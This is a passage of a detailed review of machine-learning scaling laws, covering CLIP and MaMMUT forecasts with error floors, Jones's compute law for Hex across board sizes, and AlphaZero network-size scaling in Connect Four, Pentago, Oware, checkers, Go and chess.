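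### A denser fit with an error floor

Nezhurina's team revisited the scaling law with many more small runs. They combined five network widths with three patch sizes and trained the resulting 15 models for 11 lengths, from 1.28 million to 3.07 billion samples. Most of the work used DataComp's 1.4 billion pairs, so stopping at 3 billion samples kept the models from seeing any pair more than two or three times. They also tuned the batch size, learning rate and warm-up for each run. This mattered most for the shortest runs, because the very large batches usual for CLIP leave them too few update steps. Batch sizes on their frontier range from 512 to about 91,000 pairs.

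They fitted the same formula as the 2021 study of vision transformers, E = a·(C + d)^(−b) + c, with C in billions of operations. For zero-shot ImageNet error, the constants were:

| Model | a | b | c | d, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.9 | 0.227 | 0.111 | 18.4 |
| MaMMUT | 80.0 | 0.233 | 0.076 | 19.1 |

MaMMUT is a variant of CLIP whose text network also learns to write captions. The printed values of d make sense only if they are natural logarithms, which would make d about 97 million for CLIP. With d read this way, the formula gives both models an error of about 100% at zero compute, close to the error from blind guessing. The error floors imply a maximum accuracy of 88.9% for CLIP and 92.4% for MaMMUT.

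In a backtest, the team fitted the formula with and without the floor to runs below a compute cut-off, then predicted the larger runs:

| Held-out run | Extrapolation factor | Measured accuracy | With floor | Without floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP L/16 | 1.6 | 76.1% | 74.7% | 76.9% |
| CLIP L/14 | 2.1 | 76.6% | 75.3% | 77.8% |
| CLIP H/14 | 4.6 | 78.4% | 77.3% | 80.6% |
| MaMMUT L/14, 1.28 billion samples | 1.0 | 74.9% | 74.3% | 75.7% |
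| MaMMUT L/14, 3.07 billion samples | 2.5 | 78.4% | 77.3% | 79.5% |
| MaMMUT H/14 | 5.7 | 79.4% | 79.7% | 82.5% |

Forecasts made without a floor were all too high, and the error grew with the extrapolation distance, reaching 2.2 points for CLIP and 3.1 for MaMMUT. At extrapolation factors of 1.6 and 2.1, the CLIP forecasts were 0.8 and 1.2 points too high, similar to the 0.6 to 0.7 points by which the 2022 line overestimated g/14. The lack of a floor is therefore a plausible reason for the g/14 overestimate.

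With the floor, the error no longer grew, but some error remained. Five of the six forecasts were too low, by up to 1.4 points. Four of the six measured accuracies lay outside the 95% confidence intervals, which account for uncertainty in the constants but not in the shape of the curve. Doubling the cut-off roughly halved the typical error for CLIP and left it about the same for MaMMUT.

The estimated error floor also depended on the training schedule. Nezhurina's team repeated the study with a constant learning rate, which takes much less compute. The floor hardly changed for CLIP (12.1%), but for MaMMUT it rose from 7.6% to 19.8%. A floor of 19.8% would cap MaMMUT at 80.2% accuracy, just below the 80.3% that the team's largest model later reached with the usual declining learning rate.

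### Ranking data sets and architectures

The team mainly wanted to compare methods over a range of scales. On all three data sets, CLIP had lower ImageNet error than MaMMUT at small compute but higher error at large compute. The curves crossed between 10^10 and 10^11 billion operations, roughly the compute for training a CLIP L/14 on 60 to 600 million samples. Comparing the two only on shorter runs would have led to the wrong choice for a large run. The curves crossed in the same range with a constant learning rate, so the ranking was more stable than the estimated floors.

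SigLIP replaces CLIP's batch-wide loss with one computed separately for each image-text combination. On the same training data, it scaled about as well as CLIP or slightly worse, contrary to earlier claims. SigLIP's published L/16 model reaches 80.4%, but it was trained on 40 billion samples from a private Google collection, so its advantage more likely comes from the data and longer training than from the loss. CoCa, which also learns to write captions, did worse than MaMMUT at equal compute, and its curve was too uncertain to show whether it would overtake CLIP.

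The team compared DataComp with Re-LAION, a cleaned version of LAION-2B that had shrunk to 1.4 billion pairs because many links no longer worked. DataComp gave lower ImageNet error, and the two were nearly equal on COCO retrieval. As in 2022, OpenAI's three models did better than the LAION-trained models at classification and worse at retrieval, even though the new fit used shorter runs with far less repetition.

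Pairs chosen by data filtering networks gave the best results on both tasks, for both CLIP and MaMMUT. Nezhurina's team measured these results only up to about 10^11 billion operations. The published L/14 models used about 20 times as many operations and rank in the same order. The model trained on pairs chosen by the networks leads the DataComp model by 2.2 points on ImageNet and by 3.3 points on COCO image retrieval. This supports using small runs to choose between data sets, although the larger models already existed when the team made the comparison.

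### The largest run against its forecast

The team then trained a MaMMUT L/14 on 12.8 billion samples from DataComp. The run took 35,000 GPU-hours and used just under twice the compute of the largest run in the study. The model scored 80.3%, below the fit's prediction of 82.0% (confidence interval 81.5% to 82.6%). For a CLIP L/14 trained on the same number of samples, the fit predicted 79.6%. DataComp's existing model had scored 79.2%, which is inside the confidence interval for that prediction.

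Nezhurina and colleagues attribute MaMMUT's shortfall to repeated data. The model saw each of the 1.4 billion pairs about nine times, whereas the curve was fitted to runs with little repetition and the forecast assumed fresh pairs. Repetition probably explains part of the shortfall, since other studies have found that heavy repetition reduces the benefit of longer training. But the CLIP model saw the same pairs just as often and fell short by only 0.4 points, compared with 1.7 for MaMMUT. The MaMMUT curve was also already too high in the backtest with the larger cut-off, where it predicted 80.1% for H/14, which scored 79.4% after seeing each pair about twice. Either repetition hurts learning to write captions more than learning to match images to text, or the fitted MaMMUT curve was too steep at its upper end.

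The fit correctly predicted that MaMMUT would outperform CLIP at equal numbers of samples, but it predicted a lead of 2.4 points and the actual lead was 1.1. Some of that lead comes from extra compute, because MaMMUT uses about 20% more per sample. Separating the effect of repeated samples from an error in the fitted curve would require an open dataset several times larger than DataComp's, so that a model could train on 12.8 billion samples with few repeats.

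## Hex: predicting large boards from small boards

The forecasts for image models covered changes in model size or training length on a fixed task. Jones varied the task itself by changing the size of the Hex board, and asked whether results on small boards predict how much compute an agent needs on larger ones.

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a rhombus of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides with an unbroken chain. Pieces never move or leave the board. According to a University of Alberta page on Hex, no game can end in a draw, and the player who moves first has a winning strategy on any n×n board. *Analysis of the length of optimal games of Hex game* notes that the proof of a first-player win is non-constructive, so it shows that a winning strategy exists without identifying one. Human players usually offset the first player's advantage with the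 pie rule, which lets the second player swap colours after the opening move. Jones left this rule out and had each agent in every pair move first in half of their games.

Hex is well suited to testing whether results on small boards predict results on large ones. Its rules are the same on every board size and simple enough to run very fast on a graphics processor. Chess, Go and shogi have special rules that complicate the code. MoHex, a program from the University of Alberta, plays Hex perfectly on boards up to 9×9, and Jones set its rating to zero. The best possible rating on those boards is therefore known in advance, whereas the lowest error an image model can reach is not.

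Jones also stopped at 9×9 because the tests needed a perfect opponent. According to the Alberta page, the first winning strategy for that board was found in 2003. By 2013, a team had solved only two of the opening moves on 10×10.

### About 200 models on seven boards

Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He varied the network's depth and width and the length of the training run, and kept most other settings constant. He used preliminary work to set an upper limit on each of the three for every board size. The last column of the table comes from Jones's fitted formula, which the next part explains.

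| Board | Largest network (layers × neurons) | Most samples per run | Most operations per run | Operations for perfect play (formula) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 4 × 2 | 400 million | 1×10^12 | 1.4×10^11 |
| 4×4 | 4 × 16 | 200 million | 1×10^13 | 1.0×10^12 |
| 5×5 | 8 × 16 | 300 million | 3×10^13 | 7.0×10^12 |
| 6×6 | 8 × 128 | 600 million | 4×10^14 | 4.9×10^13 |
| 7×7 | 8 × 512 | 1 billion | 1×10^16 | 3.4×10^14 |
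| 8×8 | 8 × 512 | 1 billion | 3×10^16 | 2.4×10^15 |
| 9×9 | 8 × 1,024 | 2 billion | 1×10^17 | 1.6×10^16 |

During each run, Jones saved snapshots of the agent at intervals that grew exponentially with compute, 21 in a run that reached its limit. Across all runs, he saved 2,800. Snapshots played each other 1,024 times per pair, about 700 million matches in all, and he calculated Elo ratings from the results. This took little compute by the standards of the image studies. Training took about 500 hours on consumer graphics processors (Nvidia's RTX 2080 Ti), and the matches took about 100.

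To set the zero point of the scale, Jones then had the best agents play 128 games each against MoHex, and they scored about 50%. That is the highest possible score, because MoHex plays perfectly, so it always wins when it moves first. These games therefore tested only how the agents played when they moved first. Evidence about their play as second player comes from the matches between agents.

### The fitted formula

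On each board, the compute frontier has three parts. At very low compute, agents play no better than random. Then the rating rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute until it reaches perfect play, where it stays. Jones fitted all seven boards together with what he called a change-point model. With n for the length of the board's side and C for the number of operations in training, it is

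plateau = −270·n + 570

incline = 510·log10 C − 430·n − 4,400

and the rating equals the incline, except that it never goes below the plateau or above zero. The model has only five constants for all seven boards. Board size shifts the line and lowers the plateau, but the slope of 510 is the same everywhere.

Jones's main result follows from the second equation. An agent reaches perfect play when the incline reaches zero, which happens at

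log10 C = (430·n + 4,400) / 510.

Adding one row and one column raises n by 1, which raises log10 C by 430/510, or 0.843. The compute needed for perfect play therefore increases by a factor of 10^0.843, or about 7. At a fixed amount of compute, the same step lowers an agent's rating by 430 Elo points, as long as the agent is still on the incline.

The slope of 510 points per tenfold increase in compute, which Jones rounds to 500, corresponds to an exponent of 510/400 = 1.28 in the power-law form of the Elo formula. An agent with twice its opponent's compute should then win about 71% of games. Jones gives the figure as roughly two thirds and compares it to a toy game suggested by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has compute and the highest number wins. Doubling the draws gives exactly a two-thirds chance of winning. Jones speculated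 that Hex might work the same way, with each agent choosing from a pool of strategies whose size is proportional to its compute, but he said the match could be a coincidence. The toy game has an exponent of 1, so the fitted slope is somewhat steeper. An agent with ten times its opponent's compute would win 91% of the time in the toy game and 95% under the Hex formula.

*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes the Hex result as one of the earliest examples of power-law scaling in reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from the results of their own actions. Neumann and Gros found a similar dependence on compute in Connect Four and Pentago.

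Two other figures in the paper's text don't follow from its table of constants, and both remain in the latest version, dated 15 April 2021. Jones writes that the gap between random and perfect play widens by 500 points per step in board size, but in the table it widens by 270. Jones also writes that the compute needed for any improvement over random play increases by a factor of 4 per step. Setting the plateau equal to the incline gives this compute, C, as log10 C = (160·n + 4,970)/510 for board size n, so C increases by a factor of 10^(160/510), about 2, per step.

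The figures in the text also contradict each other. If the end of the incline moves by a factor of 7 per step and the start by a factor of 4, the gap widens by only 510·log10(7/4), or 124 points, per step at a slope of 510. The table's values are consistent and agree with Jones's plot, whose rating axis goes down to about −2,000. The table puts random play on 9×9 at −1,860, whereas 500 points per step would put it 3,000 points below random play on 3×3. The calculations below therefore use the table.

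Jones had wondered whether performance would jump at some amount of compute or board size, as it might if agents suddenly discovered a key idea. He found only smooth curves, though he noted that this could be peculiar to Hex. Particular skills can still change more abruptly while the overall rating changes smoothly. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, examined Jones's strongest 9×9 agent at 21 points in training. They built positions that the agent could win only by using a known tactic, such as the bridge, in which two pieces can connect through either of two cells, so the opponent cannot block both. The agent started to do better on these tests about halfway through training and could use every winning tactic by the end, with its tree search using them before its network did.

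### Predicting boards left out of the fit

To test whether small boards predict large ones, Jones refitted the formula using only boards up to a certain size and compared it with the frontiers on larger boards. The first fit used 3×3 and 4×4 boards, and each later fit added the next size. He measured the error as residual variance, the variance of the differences between the fitted curve and the actual frontier. For each predicted board, this error fell roughly exponentially as he added boards to the fit. His plot has a logarithmic axis marked from 0.3 down to 0.003. The fits at the right-hand end of the plot already include the predicted board, so the values there measure how well the formula fits, not how well it forecasts.

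The size of the forecast errors is hard to judge because the paper does not define the units of this measure. The values are too small to be squared Elo points, since misses of just 10 points would give a variance of 100. They may be shares of the frontier's total variance. If so, a value of 0.01 on the 9×9 board would mean a typical miss of at most 93 points, because ratings there range over 1,860 points and their standard deviation can be at most half of that. A value of 0.3 would allow typical misses of up to about 500 points.

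Even modest rating errors matter when planning a compute budget, because on the incline 93 points correspond to a factor of 1.5 in compute, and 500 points to a factor of almost 10. Residual variance also averages over the whole frontier, including the flat top, where the rating is zero on every board by definition. It does not show how far off the predicted compute for perfect play was, or whether the forecasts tended to be too high or too low.

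This was a backtest, and knowledge of the large boards influenced it in two ways. Jones tried several formulas before choosing the one with five constants, and he set the limits on network size and run length for each board in preliminary work. The paper also does not compare the forecast with a simpler one, such as repeating the last observed ratio between two neighbouring boards.

The test covered large differences in compute. According to the formula, perfect play on 9×9 takes about 340 times as much compute as on 6×6 and about 16,000 times as much as on 4×4. The forecasts were best when the gap was smallest, from 8×8 to 9×9, where the compute grows only 7 times.

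### What the formula implies for 11×11, 13×13 and 19×19

Players often use boards larger than 9×9, but Jones did not publish forecasts for them. The table below is calculated from his published constants. The training times in the fourth column start from the roughly 3 hours that his fastest 9×9 agent needed on one RTX 2080 Ti to come within 50 points of perfect play, and assume that time grows in proportion to the number of operations. The last column is the predicted rating of an agent trained with 10^17 operations, the most that Jones allowed for any run.

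| Board | Operations for perfect play | Relative to 9×9 | Time on one RTX 2080 Ti | Rating at 10^17 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 | 1.6×10^16 | 1 | 3 hours | 0 |
| 11×11 | 8.0×10^17 | 49 | 6 days | −460 |
| 13×13 | 3.9×10^19 | 2,400 | 10 months | −1,320 |
| 19×19 | 4.4×10^24 | 270 million | 92,000 years | −3,900 |

Well over the compute needed for perfect play on 9×9 would give an agent an expected score of about 7% against a perfect player on 11×11. On 19×19, the same compute would put an agent only 660 Elo points above random play.

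The 11×11 figure is a fairly short extrapolation, two steps beyond the seven fitted boards. The 19×19 figure is ten steps beyond them, and errors in the factor of 7 compound with every step. Rounding alone allows values between about 6.7 and 7.3, which changes the 19×19 estimate by more than a factor of 2. The choice of rating method matters more. In an appendix, Jones fitted the model to ratings calculated in another way, and the resulting constants imply a factor of about 9.6 per step. At that rate, perfect play on 19×19 would take 6.6 billion times as much compute as on 9×9, about 25 times the estimate in the table. The small-board data also don't rule out a gradual change in the factor on larger boards.

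### Programs on larger boards

A direct test would be to train agents with Jones's recipe on 11×11 or 13×13 boards and compare their ratings with perfect play. Apparently no one has done this, and no known program plays perfectly on those boards.

Part of the formula could be tested without a perfect player, because random play can serve as a reference on any board. The constants imply that agents on 11×11 start to improve on random play at about 1.6×10^13 operations, a thousandth of the compute needed for perfect play on 9×9, and that each tenfold increase in compute then adds 510 points, as it does on smaller boards. Short training runs and matches between agents would be enough to check both predictions.

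Most published work on large boards compares programs with each other or with MoHex, which is strong there but imperfect. Young, Vasan and Hayward's *NeuroHex* (2016), which predates AlphaZero and uses a different learning method, trained a network on 13×13 for two weeks after first training it on examples. Without search, the network won 20.4% of games as first player and 2.1% as second player against a version of MoHex with one second per move. *Minimax Strikes Back* (2020) compared Polygames, an AlphaZero-type system, with a rival method called descent. It ran training for 30 days on 11×11 and played 600 games against MoHex 2.0 about every two days. Polygames evaluated three times as many positions, but descent learned much better. Jones's constants therefore apply only to his own training method.

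*Hexbot Part 3* (2026) describes a hobby project that comes closer to Jones's set-up. Its developer trained an AlphaZero-type agent from scratch on 11×11 without the swap rule, for about 24 hours on three Nvidia L4 processors. That is about three days of processor time, half of the six in the table above, but the hardware was different and the developer suspected it was running below its potential. *Hexbot Part 4* (2026) reports that the agent became too strong to be measured against the benchmark, a plain tree search without a network. Without a perfect opponent, the result doesn't show whether the agent was 50 or 500 points below perfect play.

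Programs are also hard to compare because they use different amounts of search. On 9×9, Jones found that an agent with ten times as much training compute could reach the same rating with about one-fifteenth of the search compute during play, until the search was down to a single position. His ratings and the formula apply to agents that use 64 search steps per move in both training and play, whereas the Hexbot developer used 800 network evaluations per move in training.

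The best evidence on very large boards comes from KataHex, a Hex program based on the open-source Go program KataGo. Ecosyste.ms' *katagomo* lists Zhiyang Hang as the author of the wider project. According to *KataHex 2024*, training took about six months on one Nvidia RTX 4090, including about four months on 15×15, one month on 19×19 and three days on 27×27. The compute needed for a self-play game on an n×n board grows at least as n^4, because both the work per position and the number of moves grow with the number of cells. Larger boards usually also need more search per move, which can raise the growth to n^7. These growth rates are for a single game, whereas the factor of 7 in Jones's law covers the entire training run, including the additional games and larger networks that perfect play requires.

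KataHex provides a loose check of the formula. For 15×15, the formula implies that perfect play requires 39 years on Jones's processor. If an RTX 4090 did ten times as much work per hour, KataHex's four months on one would equal about 3.3 years, less than a tenth of the requirement, so KataHex should still have been well short of perfect play. KataGomo (2025) reports that a retrained network gained 100 Elo points on 15×15 and 200 on 19×19, so the earlier version was not perfect. If KataHex had stopped improving after four months, that would have suggested that the formula overestimates the compute that large boards need. But a gain of 100 points is compatible with many other formulas, and the retrained network was a new model, so the two gains do not measure the slope. On 19×19, the formula predicts that a program with KataHex's budget would be more than 2,000 points below perfect play, but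 nobody can check this prediction.

KataHex also avoided part of the training compute that the formula describes by moving the same network from smaller boards to larger ones, whereas Jones trained separate agents on each board size. Fully convolutional networks can be moved this way because their number of parameters does not depend on the board size. For example, one network in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* (2021) had 222,464 parameters on every hexagonal board from 3×3 to 8×8.

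Cazenave, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Polygames*, had already used this method before Jones published his formula. Their network outputs a move probability for each cell, so this part works on a board of any size. To estimate who is winning, they replaced a layer tied to one board size with the average and maximum of each feature over all cells. They trained the network on 13×13, and it was "immediately strong" on 19×19. After some more training on 19×19, it beat Arek Kulczycki, then the top-ranked player on the Little Golem game server. Jones's formula does not predict when an agent will beat the best humans on 19×19, because it is unknown how far those humans are from perfect play.

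Developers have described the limits of transfer only roughly. KataHex's rule of thumb is that a network plays well on boards up to about 1.5 times as wide as the largest it has trained on. After training on 15×15, KataHex played well on 19×19, but it did not play well on 27×27 until it had also trained briefly on 19×19. KataGo's *Extra Networks* describes a Go network trained on boards up to 15×15. Its developers expected it to be weak on 19×19 compared with other programs but possibly still very strong compared with human amateurs. They also warn that a different network, trained further on 9×9 alone, will have lost its ability to judge other sizes. *Enhancing Chess Reinforcement Learning with Graph Representation* (2024) recounts that Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv handled Othello boards from 5×5 to 16×16 with a graph network, which treats the board as a set of linked points.

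These results support part of Jones's idea, since what a network learns on a small board is useful on a larger one. They do not test the factor of 7, because none of them measures how much compute it takes to reach a given rating on several board sizes. If anything, transfer should make large boards take less compute than the formula implies, since a network already trained on 15×15 does not start from random play on 19×19.

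Training can also fail at a new size, as it did for the largest vision transformers and CLIP models. KataHex's author later added a feature that limits the number of moves and continued training with it on three boards. The runs on 15×15 and 19×19 worked, but the win rates went wrong after about four days on 27×27, and the author could not find the cause.

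## AlphaZero in Connect Four, Pentago, Oware and checkers

Jones studied only one game, on seven board sizes. Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero agents on other games to see whether ratings rise with compute in the same way. They also looked for a rule that gives the best network size for a compute budget.

The first experiments used Connect Four and Pentago, which take little compute to train on but differ in structure. In Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns and try to line up four, so a player has at most seven moves to choose from. Games last about 25 moves on average. In Pentago, a player places a marble on a 6×6 board and then rotates one of its four quadrants, trying to line up five. This allows up to 288 moves per turn, but games last only about 17 moves on average.

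The networks were fully connected, meaning every neuron in a layer is linked to every neuron in the next. All hidden layers had the same width, from 4 to 256 neurons. The widest Connect Four network had only about 230,000 parameters, calculated from the layer sizes. Neumann and Gros trained each configuration six times with different random seeds, and every agent used 300 search steps per move. They took almost all settings from the example code of OpenSpiel, a public library of games and learning algorithms, and deliberately did not tune them. To calculate Elo ratings, they ran matches between all the agents in each game, 1,326 for Connect Four and 714 for Pentago.

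### Strength, network size and compute

To isolate the effect of network size, Neumann and Gros trained every network for 10,000 steps, by which point longer training added little. Elo rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Expressed as a power law, the relationship had an exponent of 0.88 for Connect Four and 0.87 for Pentago, or about 350 Elo points for every tenfold increase in size. The relationship was already linear early in training, but its slope was shallower and steepened towards these values.

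For compute, they counted the operations spent on generating self-play games:

C = S·T·F·D,

where S is the number of training steps, T the number of search steps per move, F the operations in one evaluation of the network, and D the number of new positions generated per training step. They left out the compute for updating the network because the agents ran it forwards about 2,000 times for every backward pass. The compute frontier was also a straight line, with an exponent of 0.55 in both games. Ten times as much compute therefore adds about 220 points. When they averaged the six seeds instead of taking the best runs, the exponents hardly changed, so the law also describes what a single training run can expect.

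The Connect Four and Pentago trends both flatten near perfect play. For Connect Four, Neumann and Gros compared their agents with a solver, a program that computes the best move in every position. Ratings levelled off where agents came within 10 Elo points of the solver, and the fit excludes the networks beyond that point. For Pentago, they built a nearly perfect opponent by giving their best agent ten times as many search steps and making it play the opening from a 4-terabyte database of optimal moves. The Pentago trend flattened where the largest agents came close to this opponent's level.

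Ratings calculated from games among similar agents can mislead if the agents all share the same weaknesses. Rating them only from games against the solver doesn't work either, because they win too rarely. The weakest agent was almost 1,200 points below the solver and would win about one game in a thousand, and several agents never won at all. Neumann and Gros therefore weakened the solver by adding different amounts of randomness to its choices, and rated the agents only from games against these weaker versions. The size exponent was almost identical to the one from games among the agents.

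Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) point out in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that a win rate against a fixed opponent cannot exceed 100%, even if playing strength keeps growing. A cheap smartphone can now beat a world chess champion, so games against human champions no longer separate good programs from better ones. Straight Elo lines can appear only in matches between players of comparable strength.

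Test loss was a poor guide to strength in this study. Neumann and Gros labelled positions from random Connect Four games with the solver and measured how well fully trained networks predicted the results and the best moves. As networks grew, the error in predicted results fell slightly and then rose, while the loss on moves fell but stayed far from its minimum. The choice of positions may explain part of this, since strong players rarely reach positions from random games. Their 2024 follow-up, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, used positions from the agents' own games and found that larger networks predicted the results clearly better.

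### The best network size for a compute budget

Neumann and Gros combined the two exponents into a third. A network with N parameters that trains until it stops improving reaches a strength γ proportional to N^0.88. An agent on the compute frontier has a strength proportional to C^0.55. Suppose that agents on the frontier always reach the same fraction of the strength their network would eventually attain. Then the two expressions must grow together:

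N^0.88 ∝ C^0.55, so N ∝ C^(0.55/0.88) = C^0.62.

For Pentago, the same division gives an exponent of 0.63. With ten times as much compute, the best network is about 4.2 times as large. Operations per evaluation grow in proportion to network size, so the remaining factor of 2.4 is spent on longer training. The best-known rule for language models has an exponent of about 0.5.

They compared this prediction with the sizes of the networks on the frontier, fitting only the constant that sets the height of the line. The slope matched in both games. This is a useful check, particularly because the fraction need not be constant. Agents kept improving well after they left the frontier, so the fraction is less than one and could have changed with size.

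Neumann and Gros did not test a forecast for Connect Four and Pentago, because they used the same runs to fit the exponents and to make the comparison, and held back no larger runs. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, criticise earlier studies of games, including theirs and Jones's, for not validating their predictions. This is a little unfair to Jones, who left whole boards out of the fit and predicted them.

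### Why the slope is steeper in Hex

Jones's compute exponent for Hex is more than twice the value for Connect Four and Pentago. The table includes Oware, discussed below, and two video games from Zheng's study. The last column is calculated from the compute exponent.

| Game | Exponent for network size | Exponent for compute | Expected score with twice the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | – | 1.28 | 71% |
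| Connect Four | 0.88 | 0.55 | 59% |
| Pentago | 0.87 | 0.55 | 59% |
| Oware | 0.75 | 0.37 | 56% |
| Starpilot | – | 0.60 | 60% |
| Craftax | – | 0.56 | 60% |

An agent needs about 6 times its opponent's compute for a 400-point lead in Hex, and about 66 times in Connect Four. Applying the Hex slope to Connect Four would overestimate the gain from a tenfold increase in compute, predicting 510 points instead of 220.

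Neumann and Gros say it is unclear why their exponents differ from those Jones found for Hex. They suggest that the games themselves may differ, or that the difference may arise because Jones varied both the depth and width of the network while they varied only width. Varying both may make the best achievable Elo rise faster with compute, since each amount of compute can go to a better-proportioned network. They also expect that tuning could shift their exponents, particularly tuning the number of search steps and how often the network that generates the games is updated. Researchers had already revised the exponents for language models after finding a better learning-rate schedule. Draws may also matter, since they compress the Elo scale and occur in Connect Four and Pentago but not in Hex.

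No one seems to have run the obvious experiment of training the same networks with the same code on Hex and Connect Four. The exponent was different in Oware even though the code was the same, but the Oware value is unreliable because training went wrong. The two video games have exponents close to 0.55, but this may be a coincidence. Zheng and colleagues used an algorithm without tree search and calculated Elo by comparing the scores of agents that never played each other.

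### The extrapolation to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

Neumann and Gros applied their size rule to AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from self-play, and its successor AlphaZero. Using published estimates of training compute, they found that both networks were far smaller than the rule recommends. If the rule applied to Go, chess and shogi, networks up to 100 times larger could have reached a higher rating with the same training compute.

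This is a very long extrapolation. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero had tens of millions of parameters, so the recommended networks would have had billions, around 10,000 times as many as the widest network in the study. Under the rule, a 10,000-fold increase in size corresponds to about 3 million times as much compute. Over that range, small differences in the exponent matter a lot. Using the Oware exponent for the best network size, 0.49 instead of 0.62, reduces the predicted growth in size about sevenfold. The Oware rule still puts both systems below the best size, but by much less.

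Neumann and Gros gave the main reasons to doubt that their Connect Four results extend to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. Go, chess and shogi have much larger boards and more possible moves, and AlphaZero used convolutional networks instead of fully connected ones. Their best evidence that the results do extend is that the published training curves of both systems have long tails with hardly any improvement. In Connect Four, the best use of a fixed budget is to stop training long before that stage and spend the compute on a larger network.

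Smaller networks also have a practical advantage during a game: they evaluate each position faster, so the search covers more positions in the same time. Neumann and Gros tested this in Connect Four by giving all fully trained agents equal compute per move. Ratings rose with network size at first, but the largest networks fell below the trend, and the shortfall began at smaller sizes when the budget per move was small. The size rule assumes that every agent gets 300 search steps, however much compute its network uses.

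### Larger Go and chess networks

No one appears to have published a direct test, which would involve training Go or chess networks of several sizes with the same self-play recipe and total compute. But developers have since built much stronger networks for both games, and their records show whether larger networks helped.

KataGo, the Go program that KataHex is based on, has the longest record. Volunteers have generated more than 106 million training games for its current run, which started in November 2020. In January 2022 the project began generating games with a network of 60 blocks (groups of layers), and a year later it released an 18-block network with a new design that was about as strong and faster to run. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that the 18-block networks beat the best of the older 40- and 60-block networks with equal compute for search. A 28-block version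 of the new design followed in May 2024. It ran about as slowly as the old 60-block networks, but early tests suggested it was stronger than the 18-block one even at equal thinking time. The project started using a wider 40-block network in April 2026, and in August 2026 it began switching to transformers, which its developers describe as stronger and more efficient than all their earlier models.

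The sequence is consistent with the best network size increasing as training compute accumulates, but it can't confirm the exponent because the architecture, optimiser and training data changed along with the size. Smaller networks also caught up when they trained for longer on better data. For example, in the run that ended in June 2020, KataGo produced a 10-block network that nearly matched many older 15-block ones.

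KataGo's figures also show why the training rule may mislead someone building a program to win games. Its published ratings compare networks that search the same number of positions, which favours large, slow ones. According to the project, each doubling of speed is worth roughly 150 to 250 Elo points. In Connect Four, doubling the network at equal search added only about 106 points. If Go networks gained no more than that and took twice as long to run, a doubled network would be about 45 to 145 points weaker at equal thinking time. The 28-block network shows that the trade-off can be better than this, but AlphaZero's developers could reasonably have preferred a smaller network than the rule recommends.

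In chess, the best evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) tested the program's networks without search on difficult chess puzzles. Larger transformers solved more puzzles, and a network with AlphaZero's architecture did about as well as AlphaZero. Architecture also made a large difference. *Transformer Progress* (2024) found that, without search, the program's strongest transformer was nearly 300 Elo points stronger than its strongest convolutional network, although it had fewer parameters and needed less computation. Each layer of a convolutional network passes information only between neighbouring squares, so connecting opposite corners of the board takes at least seven layers.

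*Chessformer* (2026) compares two networks of nearly equal size. In matches of 2,000 games, the Leela program gained over 100 Elo points when a transformer with 191 million parameters replaced a convolutional network with 195 million. Doubling the network would add about as much at the slope measured for Connect Four. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) found a similar effect in a model with 6 million parameters. Doubling its size raised the accuracy of move prediction by about 1.5%, and a better encoding of the squares' positions raised it by 1.83%.

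Google DeepMind trained chess transformers that play without search. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) compares models with 9, 136 and 270 million parameters, and the larger ones were stronger on every measure. The largest reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2895 against humans online, but its rating against other programs was lower. These models learned from a fixed set of 10 million games, whereas AlphaZero generates its own, and a model too large for its data overfitted. The results therefore support the general claim that size helps, but they provide little evidence about how to divide compute between model size and self-play.

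Comparisons between separately trained models are the least informative, because the models differ in data and training as well as size. In *CHSM8* (2026), a chess transformer beat a language model trained on chess text, although the language model had 13 times as many parameters. Of two models trained on game records, it beat the one with 51 million parameters by 166 points and the one with 86 million by 298, so the larger of the two was weaker.

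Larger networks did become worthwhile, as the rule predicts, but none of this tests whether AlphaZero's network should have been 100 times larger. Leela's 191 million parameters are still far short of billions, and design changes brought gains at least as large as those from doubling the network's size.

### Where larger networks played worse

Neumann and Gros had already found in 2022 that Oware did not follow the law at every network size. In this game, players pick up the seeds from one pit on a board with two rows of six, drop them one by one into the following pits, and capture seeds under certain conditions. Small and medium-sized networks followed a power law, but the largest ones had clearly lower ratings than some smaller ones. A lack of capacity cannot explain the drop, because a larger network can represent every strategy that a smaller one can.

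The fitted exponents in the table above are therefore doubtful. The size exponent of 0.75 was still increasing when training ended, and the failure of the largest networks distorted the compute exponent of 0.37. At the time, Neumann and Gros suspected that the input format caused the failure. The Oware network received the number of seeds in each pit as an integer, whereas the Connect Four and Pentago networks received only zeros and ones. Neumann and Gros had seen the same failure in an artificial game with non-binary inputs, where it disappeared once they required a new network to beat the current one before generating games.

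The 2024 follow-up added checkers, where ratings rose steadily with network size up to a point and then fell, as they had in Oware. Perfect play cannot explain the fall in Oware, because agents trained with other settings reached higher ratings. A scaling law fitted only to the smaller networks would have wrongly predicted that the larger ones would be stronger, with no sign in the fit that the trend would reverse.

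### How often positions occur

*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* proposes a different explanation, based on how often each position occurs in training. Under Zipf's law, when items such as the words in a text are sorted by frequency, the item at rank n has a frequency proportional to 1/n^α, often with α close to 1. Neumann and Gros found that the positions in AlphaZero's games follow such a law, with α mostly between 0.8 and 1.

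A simple model shows where the law comes from. Suppose every game lasts K turns, each turn offers b equally likely moves, and no two sequences of moves lead to the same position. After t turns there are b^t possible positions, and each accounts for 1/(K·b^t) of all positions played. Roughly b^t positions are at least this frequent, so each position's rank n is roughly b^t and its frequency is roughly 1/(K·n). In real games, the rules and uneven choices of moves smooth the steps in this distribution into an almost straight line on logarithmic axes.

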